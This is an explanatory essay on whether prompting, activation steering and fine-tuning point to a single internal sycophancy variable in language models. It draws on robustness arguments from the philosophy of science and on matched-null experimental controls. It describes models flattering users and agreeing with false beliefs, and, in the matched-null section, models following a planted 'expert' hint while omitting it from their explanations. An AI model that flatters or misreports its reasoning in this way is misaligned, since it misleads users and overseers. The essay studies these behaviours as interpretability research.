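# Do prompting, activation addition and fine-tuning reveal the same trait inside a language model?

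## Three ways to change a model's trait

A trait is a tendency in a language model's behaviour that recurs across many prompts. Sycophancy, one of the most studied traits, is the tendency to agree with what the user believes, whether or not it is true. Researchers can make a model more sycophantic by telling it to flatter (prompting), by adding a vector to its internal calculations while it runs (activation addition, a form of steering), or by training it further on flattering answers (fine-tuning). *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the methods by what they alter: prompting alters the input, steering the activations and fine-tuning the weights. If all three make a model more sycophantic, they may be increasing the same internal quantity. How strongly the results support that explanation depends on what each method does to the model and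 how researchers measure its effect.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token at a time. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In *On representation steering*, Zhengxuan Wu (2025) describes a typical model as having seven billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

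Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which then processes each token position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector it reads. Each adds its output to it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, write the update, layer by layer, in this form:

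r′ = r + Attn(r) + MLP(r + Attn(r))

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. It consists of a vector at each token position, which every layer reads and adds to. Anything added at layer 16 stays in the sum in later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

The weights are the numbers inside the attention and feed-forward blocks. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular text, including the residual stream.

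### Scoring sycophancy

To measure a trait, researchers first need a definition they can apply to a model's answers. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) defines a trait with a plain-language description and a scoring rubric. It describes sycophancy, roughly, as telling people what they want to hear instead of the truth. Another language model, called the judge, receives the trait, the question and the tested model's answer. It returns a number from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (strongly present), or the word REFUSAL if the tested model declined to answer. A separate prompt asks the judge to rate coherence, because too strong an intervention can turn the text into nonsense.

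Some groups use the judge's probabilities for all the scores instead of the one score it prints. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), Su, Zhou and colleagues take an average of the whole numbers from 0 to 100, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives 80 a probability of 0.50 and 60 a probability of 0.25, with the rest on other words, the result is (0.50 × 80 + 0.25 × 60) / 0.75, or about 73. They drop an answer when the total probability on numbers from 0 to 100 is below 0.25.

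A judge model's scores need to be checked against human judgments. Moskvoretskii and colleagues showed two people pairs of answers in which the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had scored one answer below 20 and the other above 70. On sycophancy, one person agreed with the judge on 27 of 30 pairs and the other on 28. That is good agreement, but the pairs were easy, so the result doesn't show how well the judge ranks answers that differ by ten points.

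The main alternative to a judge is a questionnaire with fixed answers. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 philosophical questions. In each one, the user states an opinion and the model must pick option A or B, one of which matches that opinion. The score is the log probability of the agreeing option minus that of the other, so a positive score means the model is more likely to choose the agreeing option. The paper presents each question with the options in both orders because one of its models, Gemma 2 27B, leans towards option A 93% of the time. Chen and colleagues count three outcomes (honest, sycophantic, other), so a refusal or a random mistake is not counted as sycophantic.

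A third approach uses factual questions. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) compare error rates with and without a false belief attached to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

In other questionnaires, the model describes itself, as in a personality test. These answers can change while the model's behaviour stays the same, as Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found for appetite for risk in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*.

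### Prompting

The simplest intervention is a system prompt, an instruction that the developer places ahead of the conversation. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, use one that includes the words "Agree with their opinions and tell them what they want to hear". In few-shot prompting, the developer adds worked examples, such as exchanges in which an assistant praises a bad plan. Both change only what the model reads. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, write the model as a function f that takes a context c and the tokens so far, and gives the next token:

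next token = f(p + c, tokens so far)

where p is the instruction and the plus sign means placing one text before the other. The weights stay as they were. The instruction's tokens have their own positions in the residual stream, and attention carries information from those positions to the ones where the model writes its answer. To vary the strength, Banayeeanzade and colleagues insert words such as "slightly" or "intensely". A prompt of this kind also tells the model in words what the experimenter is after, which is a source of error peculiar to the method.

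### Activation addition

Activation addition, also called steering, leaves the text and the weights alone and edits the residual stream while the model runs. It needs a steering vector v. The usual choice is a difference of two averages:

v = (mean of h on trait-showing text) − (mean of h on contrasting text)

Here h is the residual stream at one chosen layer. Subtraction removes what the two sets of text have in common, such as topic and grammar. It keeps whatever differs between them, which ideally is the trait and in practice may include more. During generation, the researcher replaces h at that layer with

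h + αv

and lets the remaining layers carry on from there. A positive α pushes towards sycophancy and a negative α away from it.

For example, suppose the residual stream h has only two numbers and averages (5, 3) on sycophantic answers and (2, −1) on candid ones. Then v is the difference, (3, 4). If h is (1, 1) and α is 0.5, the edited stream is (1, 1) + 0.5 × (3, 4) = (2.5, 3).

The researcher has to choose both the layer and α. Researchers commonly choose a layer near the middle. Kelkar and colleagues steer at layer 22 of 46 in Gemma 2 27B and at layer 32 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B. Values of α are hard to compare between models. When Kelkar and colleagues scale v to length one, they need coefficients of around 2,000 on Gemma but 200 on Qwen, whose activations are smaller. Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoid this problem by expressing the push as a fraction of the typical length of h, so a coefficient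 of 0.5 means half that length in any model.

Papers differ more in where the contrasting text comes from. Contrastive activation addition, an early and still common version, uses ready-made answers. Kelkar and colleagues apply it to about 2,000 two-option questions, each with one answer labelled sycophantic and the other honest. They read h at the last token of the prompt. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) uses 100 questions, each with a written sycophantic answer and a truthful one, and averages h over all of the answer's tokens.

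A different recipe, from the 2025 paper *Persona Vectors*, has the model write the contrasting text itself, and it has become a standard. For sycophancy it runs as follows:

1. Write five pairs of opposed system prompts. One prompt in each pair demands flattery and agreement, the other candour.
2. Put the same questions, often 20 of them, to the model under every prompt. A suitable question gives the trait room to show, for example by asking for an opinion on a friend's business idea.
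3. Have a judge model score the answers, and discard those that are incoherent or fail to follow their prompt.
4. For each remaining answer, average h over the tokens of the answer, leaving out the tokens of the prompt.
5. Average over the answers on each side and subtract.

Research groups vary the details of this recipe. Wu and Henriksson keep an answer only if it scores at least 50 out of 100 for both coherence and the trait its prompt asked for. *Neural Transparency* (2025) uses 40 questions with five pairs of prompts, which gives 400 answers. It keeps answers to the trait-showing prompts that score above 50 and answers to the other prompts that score below 50. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies the recipe to traits of a therapist, such as empathy and excessive validation. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had to adapt it for models that had not yet learned to follow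 instructions. They describe a character called Alex, who either craves approval or prizes honesty, and have the model continue a story about him.

With several vectors in hand, researchers want to know whether they point the same way. The standard measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The vectors a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) have a dot product of 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and each has length 5, so the cosine of the angle between them is 24/25 = 0.96 and the angle is about 16 degrees. The dot product of a and (−4, 3) is −12 + 12 = 0, so they are at right angles. The cosine between a and (6, 8) is 1, because the cosine doesn't depend on length, and the cosine between a and (−3, −4) is −1.

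In thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions are close to perpendicular. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers, for example, nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted each trait vector again with a different judge model, the new version had a cosine of at least 0.93 with the old one. Kelkar and colleagues compared their sycophancy vector with vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, and found cosines with absolute values below 0.17. Several of the role vectors still reduced sycophancy about as well as the sycophancy vector did.

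### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The researcher collects example conversations in which the assistant shows the trait, then trains the model to reproduce the assistant's side. At each step, the training procedure works out how a small change in every trainable weight would affect the probability of the example's next token, and moves the weights in the direction that raises it. Where a block of the model used to multiply its input by a matrix W, it now multiplies by

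W + ΔW

Researchers often train a small adapter instead of the full matrix. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves W frozen and restricts the change to a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. In a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, a square W has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, one for every 256 in W. With a rank of 1, the adapter adds one fixed vector to the block's output, multiplied by a number that depends on the input. This is close to activation addition, which also adds a fixed vector but multiplies it by the same number, α, for every input.

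Su and colleagues built a sycophantic training set by instructing GPT-5 to flatter users and validate their opinions, even wrong ones. Under this fixed instruction, GPT-5 answered 6,000 user questions each on health, careers and car maintenance. They then trained two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on the answers. Models trained on one domain also agreed excessively in the others, so what they learned was not limited to the domain they trained on.

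Fine-tuning can also make a model more sycophantic without anyone intending it. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the assistant's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content, and trained five models on them, using LoRA wherever the weights were public. When users stated false beliefs, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Not all of that is sycophancy, since the warm models' error rate was also 6.8 points higher on questions that included no false belief. Training two of the models on cold, curt versions of the same replies did not cause a comparable rise in errors, which suggests that warmth was responsible rather than fine-tuning in general. Still, fine-tuning always changes more than the intended trait, as the extra errors on questions without false beliefs show.

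### From matching scores to an internal variable

In experiments that compare two of these methods on sycophancy, both change the model's behavior. Chen and colleagues used contrastive activation addition and few-shot prompting to raise and lower the rate of sycophantic answers across three models and three datasets. At its best setting, activation addition raised the rate by 11.4 percentage points on average and lowered it by 13.2, while few-shot prompting raised it by 5.0 and lowered it by 13.4. Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions in a system prompt instead of a training set. Errors again increased when users stated false beliefs, by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another, but the effect was less consistent than after fine-tuning.

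The effect of adding a vector to the residual stream depends on the vector's direction. In the OLMo-3 model, Moskvoretskii and colleagues' sycophancy vector raised the judge's score by as much as 42.5 points out of 100, while random vectors of the same length mostly lowered it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared all three methods on one Llama model, targeting emotions instead of sycophancy. The answers expressed the intended emotion 87% of the time with few-shot prompting, 75% with a difference-of-means vector and 74% after fine-tuning.

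Researchers have drawn conclusions from results like these about what is inside the model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues write that traits such as sycophancy "correspond to linear directions in the internal activations", and Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same account. Su and colleagues go further and treat character as a "latent control variable" that fine-tuning changes and prompts can activate, though they concede that their measurements inside the model are only correlational. Chen and colleagues doubt that sycophancy is a single trait, citing evidence that agreement and praise lie along separate directions and that researchers can steer each without the other.

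An instruction, an added vector and a change of weights enter the model at different places, yet each raises the sycophancy score. One explanation for all three results is that the model computes a quantity that controls how sycophantic its answers are, and that each method raises this quantity. On this reasoning, the model contains such a quantity, called an internal variable, for sycophancy.

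## When agreement between methods is evidence for an internal variable

Scientists often argue that something exists because several different methods give evidence for it. Philosophers call this robustness, and social scientists and epidemiologists call it triangulation, which means testing one claim with several methods that are likely to err in different ways. Researchers make this kind of argument if they infer that a model has an internal variable because prompting, activation addition and fine-tuning all raise its sycophancy score. The strength of the argument depends on what exactly they claim about the model, and on what else could make the methods agree.

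### Five claims about a trait

A researcher who writes that a model "represents" sycophancy could mean any of five things. The table lists them in rising order of strength.

| Claim | Short name | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| An intervention can change the behaviour. | Changeable behaviour | Trait scores on the same questions with and without the intervention |
| Researchers can read the trait from the activations. | Readability | A measurement of the activations that predicts the trait on new texts |
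| Changing some internal state changes the trait. | Internal control | Edits to that state that change the trait more than comparable control edits do |
| The model normally uses that state to produce the trait. | Normal use | Unedited runs in which the state rises and falls with the trait, and a loss of the trait when researchers hold the state fixed |
| No other state does the same job. | Uniqueness | A search for alternatives that finds none, including when researchers block the known state |

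An internal variable for a trait must control that trait during normal use, when nobody is intervening. Trait scores alone show only that the behaviour can be changed. Similarly, we can confirm that a model will answer in French on request without looking inside it.

It is easy to overrate the evidence from reading a trait in a model's activations, which is itself easy to do. Activations carry a great deal of information about the text the model is processing, so a classifier fitted to them may detect a word like "brilliant" instead of a disposition to flatter. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) uses a chain of inequalities to warn against inferring one claim from another: present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used. Here "attributed" means that researchers have traced an effect to a few components of the model, and "perturbable" means that disturbing a component changes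 the output.

Researchers may be able to control a behavior by changing a model's internal state even if the model doesn't normally use that state to produce the behavior. This distinction matters most for activation addition. A large added vector can make a model flatter its users through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own. To show normal use, researchers need to find that the state influences behavior in runs that they have not edited.

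An internal variable can control sycophancy without being the only one that does, and showing that it is the only one is a further step. A model could compute two quantities that each raise sycophancy. Several of Kelkar and colleagues' role vectors pointed in other directions and still reduced sycophancy, which is evidence against there being only one way to control it.

### The argument from agreement

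The argument has three premises:

1. Prompting, activation addition and fine-tuning change the same trait.
2. Their errors are independent. If the model has no variable for the trait, a misleading success with one method does not make a misleading success with another more likely.
3. A variable that all three methods raise explains their agreement better than any rival explanation does.

If all three hold, the agreement makes it more probable that the model has an internal variable for the trait.

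The best-known argument of this form concerns atoms. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin pointed out that different methods of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, gave the same result. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, counts thirteen such methods. If matter had no atoms, their agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence.

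Agreement among interventions on a language model is much less surprising than agreement among Perrin's methods. His methods agreed on a quantity that could have had any of countless values, whereas the three interventions usually have in common only that they raise a score. Researchers also adjust a prompt's wording, a vector's strength or the length of training until the score goes up. All three interventions could therefore succeed quite often in a model with no variable for the trait.

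The main rival explanation is that the methods work differently inside the model but have similar effects on its answers. Scores from a judge or questionnaire are based only on the model's answers, so every successful intervention must change the output tokens, however it does so internally.

Suppose a toy model's preference for an agreeing reply over a candid one is the sum of three contributions, x + y + z, each normally zero. An instruction raises x by 2, an added vector raises y by 2 and an adapter raises z by 2. Each intervention raises the preference by the same amount, but through a different contribution. Now suppose instead that the preference equals a single variable v, which each intervention raises by 2. The scores are the same in both cases, so researchers can distinguish them only by intervening on the internal variables. Holding v at zero cancels all three effects, while holding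 x at zero cancels only the effect of the instruction.

The sum x + y + z is itself a quantity inside the model, but counting it as the internal variable makes the claim trivial, because anything that changes the reply changes the sum. A variable for sycophancy has to act before the model selects particular words. It should also act across answers that share few words, such as praise for a bad poem and agreement with a wrong date.

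The same problem arises in research on reasoning. In *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, Kim and Kim (2026) note that a correct answer can come from a general rule, a memorised pattern or a long search through candidates. They recommend changing the task or the evidence in controlled ways and seeing how behaviour changes. But they concede that even these experiments do not identify the internal mechanism, since different mechanisms may produce similar responses.

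### Whether the methods change the same trait

Long before language models existed, psychologists faced the problem that a questionnaire, an interview and a rating by classmates may all be labelled "honesty" and still measure different things. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. People's scores differ partly because of the trait and partly because of the method, for example because some people tick "yes" to everything. Researchers can separate these influences only by measuring several traits with several methods.

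The multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of the correlations between all the resulting measures. Campbell and Fiske set four criteria for it. First, measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially, which they call convergent validity. Second, these correlations should exceed those between measures that share neither trait nor method. Third, they should also exceed those between different traits measured by the same method. Fourth, the pattern of correlations between traits should be the same whichever methods researchers use. Meeting the last three criteria is evidence of discriminant validity, meaning that the measures distinguish the trait from other traits.

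In Campbell and Fiske's invented example, measurements of trait A by two different methods correlate at 0.57. Measurements of traits A and B correlate at 0.22 when the methods differ and at 0.51 when the method is the same. The correlation for trait A passes both comparisons, but it is only slightly higher than the 0.51 that comes from sharing a method.

Real data often did worse. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reprint, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings mostly reflected a general impression of each child. In a study of attitudes to authority, interview and checklist measures of attitude to one's boss correlated at −0.10. The interviews alone had suggested a general attitude to authority, because in them attitudes to one's father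 and to one's boss correlated at 0.64.

For language models, this means that an experiment on sycophancy alone cannot support the premise, however many methods it includes. Researchers would have to apply each method to several traits, such as sycophancy, warmth and extraversion. A sycophancy prompt and a sycophancy vector should then have more similar effects than a sycophancy prompt and a warmth prompt. Campbell and Fiske correlated scores across people, but with a single model something else must vary, such as the questions or the full set of traits that each intervention changes. A judge model that gives high marks to any friendly answer would cause the same problem as the classmates' general impression, making different traits look alike and different methods appear to agree.

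Campbell and Fiske regard independence between methods as a matter of degree. When two methods overlap, all the correlations between them rise. Researchers can still check whether the correlations for matching traits are higher than the rest, and this relative comparison is often the most they can do.

### Whether the errors are independent

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, gives a probabilistic argument for using several methods. If each of m methods misleads with probability p, independently of the others, then all of them mislead at once with probability p^m. With p = 0.4, three methods all mislead only 6.4% of the time.

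The calculation fails if the methods go wrong for the same reason, and Wimsatt calls the resulting agreement illusory robustness. In one of his examples, nearly all of twelve mathematical models in evolutionary biology implied that natural selection between groups is rarely important. Biologists with different sympathies had built the models, and most of the simplifying assumptions differed, but every model contained at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, each of which biased the model against group selection. When the biologist Michael Wade ran experiments on flour beetles, he found that selection between groups was a strong force.

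A shared laboratory step can also make agreement between methods weaker evidence. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, give the example of the mesosome, a structure that cell biologists reported in bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s. They saw it under both electron and light microscopes, and after several chemical treatments. Most scientists now think it was produced by the way the samples were prepared. But a conclusion can still be true when the methods share a step. In 1944 Oswald Avery and colleagues offered six kinds of evidence that genes consist of DNA, all from samples purified in the same way. Critics replied that traces of protein could explain all the results. Avery's group was right about DNA, but because of the shared purification, its evidence was weaker than six independent kinds would have been.

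Stegenga and Menon separate two meanings of independence that such arguments often run together. Methods are ontically independent if they rely on different materials, assumptions or theories. Prompting, activation addition and fine-tuning look independent in this sense, since they alter the input, the activations and the weights. What the arithmetic requires is conditional probabilistic independence. For a hypothesis H and two results E₁ and E₂, this means that each result supports H and that

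P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

P(E₁ and E₂ | not H) = P(E₁ | not H) × P(E₂ | not H)

The vertical bar means "given that". Without this condition, even evidence from unrelated instruments can mislead. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder with many suspects, half of them from La Jolla, California. Two unrelated analyses of hair and blood from the scene show that the murderer is blond and has type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% of the others in each case. However, only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both, compared with 40% of the others. Either finding alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 0.50 to 0.60, but both together lower it to 0.33.

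Prompting, activation addition and fine-tuning intervene at different places in the model, but their errors may still be related if the methods share a step, such as scoring by the same judge model or testing with the same questions.

Triangulation means using several methods and seeing whether they agree, but the advice to do it rarely comes with a way of measuring agreement. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (Gupta and De, 2026) traces the advice from social science through epidemiology to Munafò and Davey Smith, who made it a general principle in their 2018 *Nature* article "Robust research needs many lines of evidence". Gupta and De point out that it remained qualitative. The reason to triangulate is that different methods miss different things. For instance, a standard regression misses curved relationships, while a Bayesian network, which maps how variables depend on one another,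 misses hidden common causes.

### A worked example

The numbers below illustrate how much shared error weakens agreement between methods as evidence. Nobody has measured them for a real model.

Suppose a researcher gives a probability of 0.3 to the hypothesis that a model has an internal variable for sycophancy. Each of the three methods raises the sycophancy score with probability 0.9 if the variable exists and 0.6 if it doesn't. The second probability is high because a method can raise the score in many ways without such a variable. Suppose also that all three methods raise the score.

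Bayes' rule in its odds form gives the updated probability:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the variable exists divided by its probability if it doesn't. The odds before seeing the evidence are 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.429.

**Independent errors.** The probabilities multiply:

- with the variable: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729
- without it: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216
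- likelihood ratio: 0.729 / 0.216 = 3.4
- odds after: 0.429 × 3.375 = 1.446
- probability after: 1.446 / 2.446 = 0.59

**Identical errors.** The three methods always succeed or fail together, so three successes count as one:

- likelihood ratio: 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5
- odds after: 0.429 × 1.5 = 0.643
- probability after: 0.643 / 1.643 = 0.39

**A shared artefact.** Suppose that, without the variable, some artefact makes all three methods succeed 30% of the time. In the other 70% of cases they succeed independently, each with probability s. Each method's overall success rate is still 0.6, which fixes s:

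- 0.3 + 0.7 × s = 0.6, so s = 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.429
- all three succeed without the variable: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.429³ = 0.3 + 0.055 = 0.355
- likelihood ratio: 0.729 / 0.355 = 2.05
- odds after: 0.429 × 2.05 = 0.880
- probability after: 0.880 / 1.880 = 0.47

Testing the methods one at a time would not distinguish the last case from full independence, because each method has the same success rate in both. Yet the artefact lowers the probability from just above one half to just below it.

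More methods of the same kind wouldn't strengthen the evidence. A fourth success lowers the likelihood ratio in the artefact case from 2.05 to 2.03. Each method fails 10% of the time even when the variable exists, so a long unbroken run of successes begins to point to the artefact.

**One discriminating test.** Now suppose that the researcher runs a single different experiment, which succeeds with probability 0.5 if the variable exists and 0.05 if it doesn't:

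- likelihood ratio: 0.5 / 0.05 = 10
- odds after: 0.429 × 10 = 4.29
- probability after: 4.29 / 5.29 = 0.81

This test misses a real variable half the time, so it is less sensitive than any of the three methods. But a success is stronger evidence because the test rarely succeeds when there is no variable. Six independent methods of the original kind would have to agree to exceed a likelihood ratio of 10, since 1.5⁵ is 7.6 and 1.5⁶ is 11.4. If the test fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.95 = 0.53, and the probability that the variable exists drops to 0.18.

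### When variety adds less than repetition

Even when two methods have independent errors, using the second doesn't always add more evidence than using the first again. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, proved this for a simple model in which an instrument is either fully reliable or gives positive readings at random. In one of their cases, the hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5. A consequence of the hypothesis holds with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. An instrument is reliable with probability 0.2, and an unreliable one gives a positive reading 20% of the time.

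Suppose one instrument gives two positive readings. The probability of this is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.212 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.052 if it is false. The probability of the hypothesis rises to 0.212 / (0.212 + 0.052) = 0.80, compared with only 0.77 after one positive reading from each of two independent instruments. A random instrument would seldom give two positives in a row, so the repetition is itself evidence that the instrument works.

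This exception for repetition probably doesn't apply to language models. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, two instruments always do better than one if an unreliable instrument gives positive readings more than half the time. This condition reasonably describes interventions that researchers adjust until the score rises.

Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, also question whether unreliable instruments err at random. In their version, an unreliable instrument has a fixed bias, so it gives the same wrong reading every time and repeating the measurement doesn't expose the bias. With Bovens and Hartmann's numbers, one instrument then raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.65 however often researchers use it, while two independent instruments still raise it to 0.77. A judge model that favours warm wording has a bias of this kind. In other cases, though, Claveau and Grenier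 find that testing two different consequences of a hypothesis can support it less than testing one of them twice, even when the instruments are probably reliable. They conclude that preferring varied evidence is at best a rule of thumb.

### Eliminating rival explanations

Schupbach thinks independence is the wrong thing to look for. His example is Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid, which the botanist Robert Brown first saw in 1827 in the pollen of one plant. Brown suspected the pollen's unusual shape, but pollen of other shapes moved too. He then suspected a vital force, until he found that powdered rock also moved, including a fragment of the Sphinx. These experiments were far from independent, since they shared a microscope, a fluid and a way of suspending the particles, and anyone who had seen one kind of pollen move would expect the next kind to move as well.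 Each was valuable because it ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not.

On Schupbach's account, a new method adds support when the favoured hypothesis predicts that it will succeed and a rival that hasn't yet been ruled out predicts that it will fail. The discriminating test in the worked example meets this condition. A large difference between the methods is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting it. Prompting and fine-tuning differ in almost every technical respect, but if the rival hypothesis is that the judge rewards friendly wording, both hypotheses predict that both methods will raise the score.

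Researchers can test whether an intervention merely adds stock phrases of praise by scoring it on questions where the model answers only A or B. They can test whether the judge is responding to tone by counting factual errors after a user states a false belief. Neither experiment rules out the possibility that the methods take separate routes to the same output. To test that, researchers have to measure or block states inside the model.

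Some successes should count as almost no evidence for an internal variable because they follow from the definitions. Gupta and De describe an analysis that ranks price as a leading driver of revenue, when revenue is price times volume. Similarly, if a trait score counts how often a model agrees with the user, a prompt that tells the model to agree raises the score almost by definition.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like Brown's but argues that it fails for many comparisons of computer models. Part of the argument applies here. A person's weight explains the reading on a bathroom scale only if the scale works. Likewise, a variable for sycophancy explains a raised score only if the intervention raises the variable and the variable affects the answer. The hypothesis under test therefore includes both of these effects, but trait scores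 measure only the resulting answers.

Stegenga and Menon also point out that even when the methods meet every condition for independence, agreement only raises the probability of a hypothesis. The resulting probability depends on the prior probability and the likelihood ratio, and it may still be far too low to justify believing that the hypothesized thing is real. In the worked example, it was 0.59 with full independence.

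### When methods disagree

All of this assumes that the methods agree. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, warned that arguments from robustness can lead to wrong conclusions, and criticised them in cases where different kinds of evidence conflict. Hey (2015), in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, quotes Stegenga's verdict that robustness is "worse than useless" in such cases, but defends it as an aim of research. On this view, a conflict gives scientists a reason to keep working until they can explain it.

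In Wimsatt's procedure, researchers look for results that stay the same across methods, establish the conditions under which they do so, and then explain every failure. Biologists rejected the mesosome as a real structure after finding that it appeared or vanished depending on how they prepared the sample. They learned more from this dependence than from the earlier agreement between methods. Similarly, if a vector and a prompt raise sycophancy equally but differ in what else they change, that difference is evidence about how each one raises sycophancy, which matching scores cannot provide.

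### Matched nulls and fixed sites

Eftekharizadeh turns these concerns into a standard for experiments inside a model. Before researchers claim that a model uses a particular variable, they should compare their intervention with a matched null. This is a control intervention that they build with the same procedure and apply at the same place, but that carries no information about the variable. Only the difference between the two effects counts:

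specific effect = effect of the intervention − effect of the matched null

The paper's test case is close to sycophancy. Language models answered multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often as a result. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert less than 2% of the time. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation behind the explanation still uses the expert's opinion.

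One experiment copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation, which moved the model's predictions by 0.194. Activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved them by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, whatever they encoded, so the shift is weak evidence that the activations carry the expert's opinion across.

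In the main experiment, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the residual stream that encodes which option the expert named, and then edited the stream along it. In the model with the largest effect, the fitted directions accounted for about 95% of the variation they were meant to predict. Editing along them also had a larger effect than editing along random directions with the same statistical spread as the activations. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels for the expert's choice and repeated the fitting. The resulting directions carried no information about that choice, yet they reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The result therefore failed the criterion set in advance, which required this share to be reliably below 50%.

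The standard also requires researchers to choose where to intervene before they see any outcomes. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer by how well it encoded the expert's choice on one set of questions, then kept it for the final test on another set. Trying every layer and reporting the best one would favour lucky results. If each of 32 layers had an independent 5% chance of looking effective by luck, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95³² = 0.81. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring layers behave alike, but searching many layers would still make a false positive more likely.

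A further check is whether the edits are similar in size. When researchers remove the part of the residual stream that lies along a direction, the size of the edit depends on how large that part is, so two directions of equal length can produce edits of very different size. A fourth model passed the test on one measure, but its edits were unequal in this way. The design also changed which option the expert named at the same time as whether the expert agreed with the answer under discussion. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats a pass as necessary but not sufficient for a causal claim.

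For traits, each method would need its own matched null. Researchers could compare a sycophancy vector with one made by the same recipe but with the trait labels scrambled, and with another made from prompts that contrast something unrelated, such as formal and casual style. The unrelated contrast is useful because it keeps the effect of giving the model forceful, opposed instructions. They could compare a sycophancy prompt with an equally long and insistent prompt about a different trait. For fine-tuning, Ibrahim and colleagues used a control of this sort when they trained on cold replies, which kept the conversations and changed the tone.

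Failing the test shows only that one intervention, at one site and on one measure, did not produce evidence that the model uses the variable. The model may still use it through another route or encode it in a form that a single direction can't capture, so Eftekharizadeh labels such cases "not established".

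## Biases of prompting

An instruction such as "You are extremely outgoing" specifies the trait the experimenter wants, and a model trained to follow instructions will write text that fits it. The model can also answer as a pirate when asked, but a convincing performance doesn't show that it has a persistent internal variable for that role. A disposition is a tendency the model shows without being asked. A trait score after a prompt may measure only compliance, meaning how well the model acts out the description.

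How a model responds when told to act outgoing depends on how well it follows instructions and on the stereotype of an outgoing person it learned from its training text. An instruction to flatter could still work by raising the same quantity that makes the model flatter users unprompted, or through a general mechanism for acting out descriptions.

Models show stereotypes when researchers ask them to play members of a social group. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) told seven models to answer as, for example, a person over 80 or a right-wing voter. They compared the resulting changes in the models' values with real differences between such groups in the European Social Survey. On a 40-item questionnaire about values, the changes were in roughly the same direction as the human differences, with an average cosine similarity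 of 0.60. But relative to the spread of values within a profile, they were more than three times as large as the human differences, as one would expect if the models relied on stereotypes.

A prompt for one trait can also change other traits that the model associates with it. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) prompted 12 models to show self-regulation, or self-control. The prompt was more strongly associated with self-reported conscientiousness than with self-regulation, and it was associated with lower self-reported agreeableness and openness. Without the prompt, self-regulation in instruction-tuned models was associated with higher agreeableness and openness. The estimates for the prompt come from regressions on several trait scores at once, so they are not simple before-and-after differences. Still, they suggest that the prompt produced the traits that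 the models associate with a disciplined person, rather than a higher level of the models' own self-regulation.

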